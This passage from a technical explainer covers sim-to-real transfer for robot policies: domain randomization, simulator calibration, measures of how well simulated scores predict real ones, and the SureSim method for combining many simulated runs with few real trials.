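The same project trained the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, with an ordinary solving program choosing the moves. The training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A separate neural network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomization, it was off by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images, nearly the same as the 126-degree average error of a random guess. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

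*DeXtreme* (2022) reports a robot hand that turned a block to arbitrary orientations, whereas earlier work had required only those with a flat face pointing up. The hand also worked in an open laboratory instead of a special cage. But the problem is still far from solved. The robot in *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) turns a cube around only one axis, because its hand has fewer joints than a human one. In *DexMani*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 57.5% for rotating objects with a robot hand called the LEAP Hand, outperforming the other methods they tried.

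Progress has been faster in walking and flying. Aljalbout and colleagues count four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing among the successes of domain randomization. In *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), drones carried out six tasks with policies that had no real-world training. One plausible reason for the difference is that a hand constantly makes and breaks contact at several fingers, while a drone in flight touches nothing.

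### Policies that adapt as they go

The drone in the earlier example had to fly slowly because its mass was unknown, but it could work out its mass by braking briefly on the way. If it slows by 3.85 metres per second every second, its mass must be 5/3.85, or 1.3 kg, and it can safely fly at 8.8 metres a second instead of 7.1. A policy can do this only if it has some memory of what it did and what happened next. Training it over a wide range of masses then adds little to the flight time beyond the test itself.

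Peng and colleagues found that a policy that saw only the current state did nearly as well in simulation as one with a memory, succeeding 83% of the time against 91%. On the real arm, the gap widened to 67% against 89%. The memoryless policy had only 12 real trials, so this result is only suggestive. Akkaya and colleagues likewise found signs that their network's memory adapted to the hand during a trial.

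*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains mathematically why memory matters. It models randomized training as a problem in which one environment is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the policy is not told which. Its proofs bound the sim-to-real gap by analysing how quickly a learning algorithm could master an unknown environment.

In a simplified version of the argument, there are M equally likely simulators, and the real world exactly matches one of them. A policy's shortfall in a simulator is the score of the best policy for that simulator minus the policy's own score. If the average shortfall is d, the shortfalls add up to M · d. None of them is negative, so the shortfall in the real world can't be larger than M · d.

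We still need to show that d is small. Suppose a procedure can identify its simulator within 20 steps and then do as well as the best policy for that simulator. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, this procedure loses at most 20 points. The policy that maximizes the average score must do at least as well on average, so d is at most 20. With ten simulators, the real shortfall is then at most 200 points. In an episode of 10,000 steps, that is at most 0.02 points per step, and this limit shrinks as episodes get longer. A policy without memory can't carry out such a procedure, so the argument gives no guarantee for it.

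The guarantee depends on three strong assumptions. The real world must match one of the simulators, training must find the best policy, and the policy must be able to work out which simulator matches without doing lasting damage. For example, a drone must be able to estimate its mass without crashing. Real robots rarely meet the first assumption exactly, so the theory is more useful for explaining what helps than for guaranteeing how a particular robot will perform.

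Some methods train the adaptation separately. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which one network learns in simulation to compress the hidden physical properties into a short list of numbers that the policy takes as an input. The real robot has to estimate these numbers from its recent experience. This approach is most useful when conditions change during operation, as when a walking robot picks up a load or steps from concrete onto sand, because no fixed simulator setting would be right for long. It can still fail if the change is sudden or unlike anything in training.

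### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements from the real system. Engineers can use it instead of preparing a policy for a wide range of conditions. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated robot hands and adjusted the simulator until the joints moved alike. They noticed that the near segment of the real robot's finger bends before the far one, while in their simulator both moved by about the same amount. They had to add simulated tendons and pulleys before they could fit the parameters properly.

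System identification works best when the simulator's equations are right and the parameters are stable and easy to measure. In the drone example, weighing the drone would make the wide range of masses unnecessary. Engineers usually combine measurement with randomization. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) describes work with a small aircraft that can change the angle of its propeller blades. The researchers estimated its drag and motor lag from test data, then randomized around the fitted values, increasing the noise and uncertainty as training went on. The aircraft performed flips without further training.

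If a simulator's equations are wrong, no choice of parameters will fix them. For example, a simulator that treats a soft rubber gripper as rigid will be wrong at every value of friction. Engineers can then train a residual model, a neural network that learns the difference between the simulator's predictions and the real robot's behaviour. For state s and action a, the corrected prediction is f(s, a) + c(s, a), where f is the simulator's prediction and c is the learned correction. Other versions correct the action that goes into the simulator instead of the prediction. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend residual models for large mismatches of this kind. Their examples include a soft pneumatic arm and friction that a standard model had missed.

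A residual model needs real data and is likely to be accurate only in situations similar to those in the data. This can be a serious problem during training, because a strong optimizer may find situations where the model's errors increase the reward, just as it finds bugs in an ordinary simulator.

When a robot will work in one known place, engineers can build a simulated copy of it, an approach called real-to-sim. For a kitchen robot, they reconstruct the shapes of the counters and cupboards from photographs, work out how the doors and drawers move, and reproduce how everything looks. Aljalbout and colleagues consider current methods very effective for appearance but say a considerable gap remains in working out from video how things move. The copy also goes out of date when somebody rearranges the kitchen.

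Most of these methods work better in a loop, in which engineers run the policy on the robot, correct the simulator where it was wrong, and train again. A policy said to transfer "zero-shot" normally did no learning on the real robot, but its developers may still have used real data. Sun and colleagues, for example, describe zero-shot deployment, but their method includes system identification, compensation for delays and a model of the sensor noise, which all depend on the real machine. A successful transfer is therefore evidence about both the simulator and the engineers' work in correcting it, so another team with the same simulator may not get the same result.

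### How much randomization is enough?

There is no agreed way to choose the ranges, and a recent project with small aircraft shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether they were right. For *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko built a fixed-wing drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan to intercept larger drones of the kind used for long-range attacks. A neural network steers it directly, using position estimates from a single camera in the nose.

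The researchers made three flights to measure the aircraft's aerodynamics. The model was rough, but they judged it "good enough" because randomization would cover the remaining errors. Training had ten stages, and the randomization of the aircraft's parameters rose from 1% around the measured values in the first stage to 30% in the last. The researchers describe this as training with up to 30% randomization, but according to their schedule, the policy that flew did not get past the ninth stage, where the figure was 25%.

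In real flights, the drone reached a stationary virtual target, which existed only as computed camera data, in five of six attempts. It came within 3 metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight. Against a real aircraft whose pilot was trying to evade it, the researchers counted three successes in six. This figure is hard to compare with the simulation, where success also meant coming within 3 metres, because the pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision and the target's flight log was corrupted. In still images from the three successes, the drone was roughly 3, 6 and 8 metres from the target, although it probably came closer.

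Several failures had little to do with aerodynamics, so varying lift and drag in training would not have prevented them. In one attempt, the drone chased a bird or another aircraft that the camera software had mistaken for the target. The simulator did not include this kind of error. The two virtual runs that the pilots aborted probably failed because of a bad estimate of the target's position. Earlier flights had gone badly because the onboard software supplied data 10 to 20 times a second, while the policy had trained with data supplied 40 to 50 times a second.

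After the flights, the researchers found a bug in the training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They take the successful flights as a sign that the policy is robust. This is partly justified, but the bug made the simulated task harder than the real one. A bug that made turning twice as easy could have taught the policy to attempt turns that the real aircraft could not complete.

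Van Hamersveld and colleagues took the 30% figure from earlier work. They say that so much randomization reduces performance and may not have been necessary, and that they don't know at what point the policy would stop working in reality. They flew only one policy, which isn't enough to answer either question. The policy's caution also came from its reward, which strongly favoured keeping the target in view and avoiding steep angles to the airflow.

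Using the same percentage range for every parameter is also crude. The three measuring flights gave −0.17, +0.13 and −0.22 for the coefficient that describes the sideways force from the rudder. The fits were so poor that the true value could easily differ by more than 30% from the −0.18 used in training. For quantities that engineers can measure well, such as wingspan, a 30% range is far wider than necessary. Basing each range on the uncertainty of its measurement would probably reduce performance less and cover more of the real errors.

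The most direct way to find out how much randomization is enough would be to train several policies with different amounts and fly them all. Each policy would need about 58 attempts to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole study had 20. Another option, which needs fewer real flights, is to test the policies in simulators with deliberately wrong parameters, find the values at which each one starts to fail, and fly the real aircraft only in conditions near those limits. This works only if the real aircraft fails under roughly the same conditions as the simulated one.

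## Testing whether a simulator predicts real results

The interception drone's 20 flights tested only one policy, so they could not show whether its simulator would have separated a good policy from a bad one. Testing that requires simulated and real scores for several policies. Predictivity is how well the simulated scores forecast the real ones, and it differs from fidelity. A simulator with crude graphics that hamper every policy about equally can forecast better than a realistic-looking one with a physical error that helps some policies much more than others.

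### Running the comparison

A team picks several policies and fixes the task, the starting positions, the time limit and the rule for success. It then runs every policy in paired trials, in simulation and in the real world, and compares the policies' absolute scores, their ranking and how they failed.

Most of the work goes into matching each real run to its simulated counterpart. For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a tabletop with an SO-101, a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and ran five policies on 45 layouts of household objects. To set up each real layout, Hickok overlaid the simulated objects' outlines on the overhead camera's view. Hickok alternated four of the policies in blocks so that gradual changes in the equipment would not favour one of them. Over the 225 real runs, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed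 by at most 7%.

### Gap, correlation and order

Suppose a warehouse tests four policies for a robot that stocks shelves, with these invented results:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| B | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| C | 76% | 46% | 30 points |
| D | 60% | 32% | 28 points |

The mean gap, the average of the last column, is 30 points. Any negative gaps would offset positive ones in this average, so a team should also check each gap.

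The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x is a policy's simulated score, y its real score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. Here the averages are 80 and 50, the numerator is 712, and the denominator is √(736 · 744), about 740, so r is 0.96. Because the formula subtracts each average, adding another 10 points to every simulated score would not change r.

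Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only their order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. If d is the difference between a policy's place in simulation and its place in reality, and there are n policies without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

All four policies have the same rank in simulation as in the real world, so ρ is 1. If the simulator had ranked C above B, those two policies would each have been off by one rank, and ρ would have been 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

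The warehouse manager can therefore use this simulator to pick the right policy. But if she promises her customers a 96% success rate, she will overstate it by 26 points. Subtracting the mean gap from each simulated score reduces the error, but still predicts 58% for policy B, whose real success rate was 52%.

Spearman's ρ counts every swap of neighbours equally, even though confusing two policies whose real success differs by one point does no harm. Many robotics papers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in real success. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so lower is better. If the simulator had swapped B and C, the differences would be 0, 6, 6 and 0 points, giving an MMRV of 3 points, or 0.03.

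None of these measures captures how a policy fails. A policy might drop half its simulated boxes because it grips them too weakly, and half its real boxes because it misjudges how far away they are. The gap between its simulated and real scores would be zero, but a team that fixed the grip would improve only the simulated score.

### Sliding along walls, and other lessons from navigation

Some of the earliest measurements of this kind come from robot navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory to make a simulated replica and ran nine navigation policies in both. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 with the simulator settings used in a public competition in 2019, so a lead in that competition was very weak evidence that a policy would perform better on the robot.

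The main cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping, and the policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space that a real robot cannot cross. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including switching off the sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. They judged the settings by the real results of the same nine policies, so the correlation would probably be a little lower for new ones.

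Training with more realistic physics does not always make a robot perform better in the real world. For *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for four-legged robots, some in simulators that computed the physics of the legs and some in a much simpler simulation that just moved the robot's body as commanded. The policies from the simpler simulation did better on a real robot. Those trained with detailed physics got less practice, because the physics was slow to compute, and they also adapted to its errors. This result applies to training, and a detailed simulator could still be the better place to test a policy.

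How much a policy's performance drops in the real world also depends on its inputs. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent robots to find objects in unfamiliar homes. One method used a single network to turn camera images directly into movements, and its success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes. A modular method, which first built a map of the objects and then decided where to go, did about as well in simulation and succeeded in 90% of its real attempts. The simulated scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either method. The researchers attribute the gap in real-world results mainly to the images, because simulated rooms do not look enough like real ones. The modular method decided where to go using its map, which looks much the same in simulation and in real homes.

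Gervet and colleagues also found that robots failed for different reasons in simulation than in reality. A team that tried to fix the simulated failures could spend months on faults that never occur in a real home.

### Robot arms: studies with high agreement

More recent studies mostly test robot arms. Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

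*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement so far between simulated and real results. It presents a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and compares simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real attempts from RoboArena, a project that spreads real-world testing over many contributors. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things such as drawers were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

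The real robots worked in different scenes from the simulated ones, and RoboArena gives partial credit, whereas the simulated task counts as a success once the object is a centimetre off its support. The gap between the simulated and real scores is therefore not meaningful. The agreement on ranking is more impressive, though, because nobody built the simulated rooms to copy the real test scenes.

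Kim and colleagues also found that the size of one model's lead over another can depend on how the instructions are worded. Two of the models, π0 and its successor π0.5, were within 1% of each other when the instructions used phrases that were common in the training data. With other phrases, the gap was 14%. Simulated and real tests of the same two policies could therefore give different results just because the testers worded their instructions differently.

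In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated objects that most simulators model badly. Their robot packed a plush sloth into a box, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a T-shaped block to a target. They scanned the workspace with a phone and reconstructed it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can show it from any angle. They modelled the physics of each object as a mesh of points joined by springs, and adjusted the model until the simulated object moved like the real one in a video of someone handling it.

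Four kinds of policy, saved at several stages of training, attempted each task from matching starting positions. The Pearson correlations between simulated and real results were 0.944 for the sloth, 0.901 for the rope and 0.915 for the block. In another simulator, Isaac Lab, they were 0.237 for the rope, which was modelled as a chain of rigid links, and 0.649 for the block. The researchers could not get a stable simulation of the sloth in Isaac Lab.

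They then removed one kind of realism at a time. Without a correction that matched the phone's colours to those of the robot's cameras, the correlation for the block fell from 0.915 to 0.529, because the policies saw the block differently and so pushed it differently. Using the wrong friction instead lowered it only to 0.905. For the sloth, physics mattered more than colour. Giving every spring the same stiffness lowered the correlation from 0.944 to 0.694, while leaving the colours uncorrected lowered it to 0.805. Extra fidelity improves the forecast only when it concerns something that determines whether policies succeed, which varies from task to task.

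A high correlation can also hide errors that cancel out. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned panoramic photographs into simulated rooms and varied the furniture, lighting and objects. They tested four kinds of policy in the training setting, in a new scene, with new objects, and in a new scene with new objects. Averaging over three tasks gives 16 pairs of simulated and real scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91. The overall averages are also close, at about 54% in simulation and 52% in reality.

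The simulated and real scores matched much less closely on individual tasks. Averaged over the same 16 combinations, success at folding cloth was 46.6% in simulation and 27.5% in reality, while success at opening a microwave was 58.5% in simulation and 71.3% in reality. The simulated results were right on average but would have badly misled someone who wanted a robot to fold laundry. The policies also seem to have learned from different data, with 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests and 50 human demonstrations for the real tests. If so, the study compares training methods, and the gaps cannot be attributed to the simulator alone.

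*X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. The simulator's arms repeat real movements to within millimetres. A correlation for one model can show whether the tasks that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, but not whether the simulator ranks different models correctly.

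### When the order is right and the scores are wrong

Hickok's results are much like those from the invented warehouse. Four of the five policies were pretrained vision-language-action models, which Hickok trained further on demonstrations recorded in the simulator, without any real data from the test setup. The fifth was a language-model agent that wrote code to locate and place objects and used one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp them.

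| Policy | Simulated successes (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 38 | 29 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 points |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality, so the rank correlation ρ is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.90. There are 120 ways to order five policies, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the match is fragile, because the last two policies had eight and seven real successes, and different outcomes in two runs would have swapped them and lowered ρ to 0.9.

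The simulator predicted the gaps between policies less reliably than their order. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation and by 29 in reality. A buyer who thought an 11-point lead too small to justify paying more for the better policy would have made a mistake.

Because the trials were paired, the results also show how well a single simulated run predicts the real result on the same layout. Across all five policies, the real run succeeded in 69 of the 126 cases (55%) where the simulated run had succeeded, and in 10 of the 99 cases (10%) where it had failed. On this evidence, the simulator predicted failure much more reliably than success.

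Some of the causes were simple physical differences between the simulated and real objects. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. Hickok thinks this largely explains the low real scores on the bin tasks. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. A heavier bin would probably shrink the gap considerably, but researchers would need to measure it again.

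Agreement can also come from making the real test more like the simulated one. The simulator paused while the language-model agent computed its next step, and in the real trials the arm held still and the clock stopped during that time. The agent's median real run took 197 seconds, against 38 for Galaxea 0.5. The delay affects neither the simulated score nor the real one, but it would matter a lot if the objects were moving along a conveyor belt.

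Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. That fits these five policies, but it isn't a general rule, as Lu and colleagues' microwave results show. Video world models can err in the same direction. These are neural networks that learn from recordings of robots to generate the video that would follow from a policy's actions, so nobody has to program any physics. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo and colleagues, 2025) used one to score policies and found that it ranked them correctly. However, it underestimated their success when their actions resembled those in its training data and overestimated it when they did not. Overestimation is the more worrying error when testing new policies, because they are likely to do things that are not in the recordings.

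In a separate experiment, Hickok compared how a model failed in reality and in simulation. One copy of the model learned from real demonstrations and worked on the real arm, while another learned from simulated demonstrations and worked in the simulator. They attempted 906 matching tasks, though not from identical starting positions. In the tasks that involved placing or moving an object relative to others, most failures with familiar objects were placement errors (69% in reality and 62% in simulation). With unfamiliar kinds of objects, most failures came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it (74% in reality and 93% in simulation).

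The match was much weaker for individual tasks. The two copies had the same outcome 66% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. When both failed, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. A simulator like this can help a team decide what to work on next, but it can't predict what will happen on a particular table.

### When the order is wrong too

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine models tested in both the simulated and real-world parts of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on whether the measure was success rate, the furthest progress in each run, or how close failed runs came to success. InternVLA-A1 had the second-highest real-world success rate of the nine but tied for seventh in simulation.

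The two parts of the benchmark share only six comparable tasks, so some of the disagreement between them may come from differences in the tasks rather than from the simulator. Even on the shared tasks, all nine models made less progress on average in reality than in simulation. The drop was large for hanging mugs and inserting tubes but small for stacking bowls and sweeping blocks, and the models did slightly better in reality at filling a pen holder.

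*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a better-controlled comparison, because the same five models did the same nine tasks in several simulators and on a real arm. The tests also varied the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.70 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

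These averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five models correctly when the instructions changed. When the lighting or image quality changed, its rank correlation was zero, and it placed the model that was best in reality fourth. It also misranked how much each kind of change affected performance. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects lowered performance most, followed by new layouts, but in VLA-Arena new layouts lowered it by far the most. REALM was the only one of the three to rank all four kinds of change correctly.

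SIMPLER scored low even though its developers, who also introduced the MMRV, designed it specifically to predict real results and had shown that it could rank real policies. Their evidence came from particular robots, scenes and policies, and the simulator's ability to predict real results did not carry over to new ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from which policies the researchers chose. Suppose a simulator's score for each policy is its true success rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team makes 20 real attempts per policy. For policies that succeed about half the time, chance gives the measured real rate a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the true rates of the policies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is about

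20² / √((20² + 10²)(20² + 11.2²)) ≈ 0.78.

If the policies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same calculation gives 0.18, although the simulator is just as good. Even a perfect simulator would reach only about 0.41 here, because 20 attempts are too few to rank such similar policies reliably.

Zhang and colleagues included policies from early and late in training, and Lu and colleagues combined easy and hard conditions. Both choices spread out the scores. In the RoboDojo results, by contrast, one model succeeded in 17% of its real attempts and the other eight in less than 5%. The published percentages are consistent with about 170 real attempts for most models, so the second-place model succeeded about eight times and the sixth-place model three times. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is about 0.71 with all nine models but about 0.19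 without the best one, so nearly all the apparent agreement comes from that one model.

How well a simulator predicts real results also depends on the task. Errors in simulated contact rarely change the outcome when a robot drops a block into a wide bin, but they easily can when it inserts a tube. Kim and colleagues got their highest correlation for picking things up, which tolerates errors relatively well.

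Another reason is how closely the simulator fits the test scene. Zhang and colleagues scanned the actual table and fitted the physics to the actual rope, so their simulator may work very well for that rope but no better than others for a garden hose. The policies may also need to be adapted to the simulator. In the tests with REALM, the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the researchers gave the models a small amount of extra training in the simulator. A pretrained model can do badly in simulation just because the images differ from those in its training data, and a little extra training corrects this. With too much, the models start to memorize movements, and their scores no longer reflect how well they handle new situations.

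When two published correlations are compared, the number of policies tested and the range of their real scores matter at least as much as a difference in the second decimal place. A correlation of 0.6 among closely matched policies, with hundreds of real attempts for each, can be better evidence for a simulator than a correlation of 0.9 across a mixture of good and very poor policies.

### Does the result extend to a much stronger policy?

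Nearly all the policies in these studies are mediocre by human standards. Suppose simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.95 across ten policies, whose real success rates run from 20% to 70%. An eleventh policy then scores 99% in simulation, above the best human operators. The correlation is weaker evidence about this policy, because none of the first ten succeeded more than 70% of the time in the real world.

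The correlation is a good reason to expect the new policy to beat most of the ten in reality. The simulator evidently reproduces much of what separates weak policies from better ones, such as finding the right object and keeping hold of it. But the correlation does not justify expecting 99%, or expecting the policy to beat the human operators, who were not among the ten.

The new policy lies outside the range of the evidence. A straight line fitted to the four warehouse policies predicts a real success rate of 69% for a policy that never fails in simulation, and it cannot predict a higher rate for any policy. Results from Lu and colleagues show that simulated scores can predict real ones poorly even within the tested range. The policy type ACT scored 49% in simulated new scenes and 28% in real ones. π0, with new scenes and new objects, scored 52% in simulation and 68% in reality. Their real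 scores were 40 points apart although their simulated scores were nearly equal, and the stronger policy did better in reality than in simulation.

The kinds of failure also change as policies improve. A correlation measured on mediocre policies depends mostly on common failures, such as missed grasps. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time rarely misses a grasp, and its remaining failures may come from a worn gripper or a reflection in the camera. The ten weaker policies provide almost no information about whether the simulator reproduces those failures accurately, because such failures barely affected their scores.

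The most serious problem is that superhuman policies are usually trained differently from the policies in these studies. The policies that Zhang and colleagues tested had learned only from real demonstrations, and the π models that Kim and colleagues tested had learned mainly from real data, so neither had a chance to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Hickok's four models did train on simulated data, but they copied human demonstrations, which gave them little chance to find tricks that no human would try. A superhuman policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, with years of simulated practice in which it is likely to find any error that raises its score. The navigation policies that slid along walls are the clearest example, and simulation optimization bias makes some overestimate of real performance likely even without such an obvious flaw. A correlation measured on policies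 trained outside the simulator can therefore be too favourable for a policy trained inside it.

Stronger policies do not always lose more performance when they move from simulation to the real world. Hickok's language-model agent had the highest simulated score of the five, and its score fell by 20 points, close to the average of 21. But its extra ability came from a language model that had not been trained in the simulator, and at 84% it was far from superhuman.

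A better check is to include the strong policy itself in the paired trials, along with several earlier versions from the same training run. If real success keeps rising with simulated success, training in the simulator is still useful. If simulated success keeps rising while real success levels off or falls, the policy has probably begun to learn the simulator's errors. Zhang and colleagues plotted such curves for their policies. In one case, success at packing the sloth peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the real robot. That policy was learning from real demonstrations, so the test could not show whether simulated and real success would also have matched for a policy trained in the simulator.

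This kind of check requires many real attempts when the policies being compared almost always succeed. By the statistical standard applied earlier to the interception drone, a team needs about 280 real attempts with each policy to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 95% one. Few of the studies described here included that many, which is one reason for methods such as SureSim that combine a few real runs with many simulated ones.

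## Estimating real performance from many simulated runs and few real ones

A team that can test a policy only a few dozen times in the real world can often run it a million times in simulation. The simulated runs can make the estimate of real performance more precise, but only if the team also measures how simulated outcomes relate to real ones.

### Why more simulated runs don't remove the bias

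Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, and its developers don't know the real rate. More simulated runs would give them a more precise estimate of the simulated rate, but that estimate would still be about 20 points above the real rate. The 95% confidence interval would be about 84% to 96% after 100 simulated runs, and about 89.94% to 90.06% after a million.

The error of the simulated estimate has two parts:

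simulated average − real rate = (simulated average − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − real rate).

An estimate of real performance from simulated runs has two sources of error. One is chance, and this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of runs N grows. The other is the simulator's bias, which does not depend on N. The confidence interval covers only the error due to chance, so more simulated runs narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

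Real runs don't have the simulator's bias, but there are usually too few of them for a precise estimate. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, 20 real attempts give a 95% confidence interval that extends about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Suppose the developers draw 20 settings at random and run the policy in each one, both in simulation and in reality. It succeeds 17 times in simulation (85%) and 14 times in reality (70%), so the simulated success rate was 15 points too high in these settings. Subtracting 15 points from the 90% average over a million simulated runs gives an estimated real success rate of 75%.

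The estimate is higher than the 70% from the real runs alone because the 20 settings seem to have been harder than average. The policy succeeded in 85% of them in simulation, compared with 90% overall. If settings that are hard in simulation also tend to be hard in reality, the real rate across all settings is probably a little above 70%.

This method gives the right estimate on average, however biased the simulator is, because the average simulated score plus the average difference (real minus simulated) equals the average real score. But the settings tested both in simulation and on the real robot must be a random sample of the settings that matter. If the developers test only the easiest layouts on the robot, the correction will be wrong.

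Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a robot arm that had to grasp an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, they made 1,000 simulated runs and three separate sets of 20 paired trials, then compared the estimates with performance in 300 other real runs.

| Policy | Estimates from 20 real runs | Estimates after adding simulation | Result of 300 real runs |
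|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The largest error fell from 10 points to 6 for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 for π0, but three sets per policy are too few to measure the improvement reliably. All three corrected estimates for π0.5 were also too high, so their closeness to one another makes them look more accurate than they were.

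The correction assumes that the scores from real runs are correct, so if a program marks those runs, any mistakes it makes carry over into the estimate. Automatic marking is still unreliable. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test of 13 programs that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

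### How SureSim works

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called SureSim that has a guaranteed confidence interval. It assumes that the settings are independent draws from one distribution, that every score lies between 0 and 1, and that engineers can build a simulated counterpart of each real setting. Engineers must also choose at random which settings to try on the real robot. The method makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy.

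The team draws n + N settings, runs the policy in all of them in simulation, and also runs it in the real world in n of them, picked at random. The estimate is the average simulated score over all n + N settings, plus the average of the real score minus the simulated score over the n settings with both.

To get a confidence interval, SureSim first turns each setting into a single number. For a setting without a real trial, this is the simulated score f. For a paired setting with real score Y, it is

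f + ((n + N)/n) · (Y − f).

The estimate is the average of these numbers. With 60 pairs and 700 other settings, the factor (n + N)/n is about 12.7, which is the number of settings each pair has to represent.

SureSim then tests every possible value m of the true average with a betting game. A gambler starts with one coin and bets on whether the numbers will be above or below m, with stakes that depend only on the numbers seen so far. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one coin into ten is at most 1 in 10. SureSim therefore rejects every m at which the gambler reaches ten coins, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval. This works even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, so the guarantee holds for small samples too.

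Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,100 models from an existing collection. They gave runs partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. To reduce the effect of luck, they averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real starting position, which required no extra real runs.

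The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Each of the 60 paired trials used a different object, and its real score was the average of five attempts. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. With 700 additional simulated objects, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real scores alone. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have required roughly 80 real objects instead of 60. For the second policy, a version of π0 trained to put objects into a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%.

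Simulation did not help in another test of π0, which left out the hardest of the four starting positions. π0's average real score rose to 0.98, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, so the simulated scores did not predict which real attempts would go badly. They still varied, so correcting for the simulator added noise. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014.

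The guarantee also depends on the extra simulated objects being a fair sample of the same population as the real ones. In the more successful π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.82 for simulated versions of the real objects but 0.77 for the extra objects, which lowers the estimate of real performance from about 0.83 to 0.78. The difference could be due to chance, but if the extra objects are harder, the lower figure describes performance on a different task.

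### How much a paired trial is worth

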